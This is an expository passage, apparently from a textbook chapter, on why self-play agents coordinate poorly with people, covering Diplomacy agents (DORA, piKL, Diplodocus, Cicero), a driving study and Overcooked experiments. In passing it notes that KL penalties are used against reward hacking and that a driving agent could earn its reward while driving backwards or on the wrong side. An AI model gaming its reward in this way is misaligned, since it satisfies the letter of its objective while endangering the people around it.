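A game could have two cars meet on a narrow road and give both drivers a point if they pass safely. An agent that practises with copies of itself may settle on keeping left or keeping right, and earns full reward either way. If it settles on the left and then meets people who keep right, it crashes every time. More practice with copies won't help, because it already earns full reward with them.

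Diplomacy poses this problem on a larger scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all of them reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so progress usually takes allies. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, the share

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

In Diplomacy, a player with ten centres facing three players with eight each scores 34%. This reward is as easy to compute as the one in Go. But DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human games, did poorly with people in the full game, although it was superhuman in a two-player version.

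Jacob and colleagues addressed this with a planning method called piKL. It treats every player as someone who wants a high score but also tends to play the way people do. Each player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from human games. This is the same kind of KL-penalised objective that designers use against reward hacking, but here it also predicts what the other players will do. The method goes round all the players repeatedly, adjusting each one's policy to the others', until the policies settle.

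Suppose people choose a certain attack 10% of the time and a safer order otherwise, and the attack earns two percentage points more of the final score than the safer order. The method predicts the attack 12% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 45% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.001$.

In Diplomacy without messages, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted people's orders about as well as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% more than planning with no penalty for departing from human play, so a little human influence made the agent stronger as well as easier to understand.

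### Diplomacy against people

Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into self-play RL and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. It models other players as following human habits to varying degrees, but plays mostly to maximize its own score. They entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a 200-game tournament in which players could not send messages. Each game had one agent and six people, none of whom knew which player was the agent.

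| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play, strong human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play, weaker human anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | RL against cloned players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play, no human games | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be about 14%. Each agent played only 50 games, and the averages have standard errors of three or four points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these errors.

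Another agent started from a cloned policy but trained by self-play without an anchor. It scored 15% against a mixed group of other programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. As with AlphaStar, starting from human play helped much less than continuing to use it during later training.

Cicero, the agent in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), also talks with other players, using a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games. Before each message, a planning module based on piKL chooses orders for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and the language model writes a message that fits them. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the cloned policy assigns that withdrawal a higher probability, and the planner then checks whether England would gain by breaking the promise.

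Cicero learned to judge positions through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. The researchers didn't simulate conversations during this training because that would have taken too much computation. They relied instead on the human games, where the players' orders already reflected what they had said to each other.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. These games show that the whole system works with people, but not how much the planning and the messages each contributed.

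### Thirty minutes of driving

A simulated driving experiment from June 2026 suggests that an agent may need very little human data for this purpose. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave a driving agent +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An agent could satisfy that reward while driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road. An earlier self-play system used nine separately tuned reward terms to address such problems.

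Cornelisse and colleagues instead kept the simple reward and added a KL penalty towards a policy cloned from a small amount of human driving. Every agent practised for the equivalent of about 63 years against copies of itself. The researchers then tested it among cars that followed recorded human routes:

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions it caused | Left the road | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
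| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With half an hour of human driving, the agent caused a third as many collisions as with self-play alone, and fewer than the imitation system trained on 52 days of driving. It also left the road more often, so its rate of full success hardly changed. The human data mainly made the agent safer for others on the road. That is usually a good trade for a car, but the success rate alone doesn't show the improvement in safety.

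The recorded cars also can't react to the agent. A real driver might brake when the agent cuts in, or get confused when it waits too long.

Studies of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward, have a similar problem when they test agents with simulated human partners. These partners are models of human play, and may behave oddly when a teammate does something the recordings don't contain. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) tested a form of imitation that also models what a player might be saying to themselves. In one kitchen it earned 151.8 points with a simulated partner, compared with 115.8 for plain cloning. To avoid relying only on simulated partners, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) also tested its agent with real people. By adapting to what its partner was doing, the agent earned 22% to 47% more shared reward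 than an earlier method.
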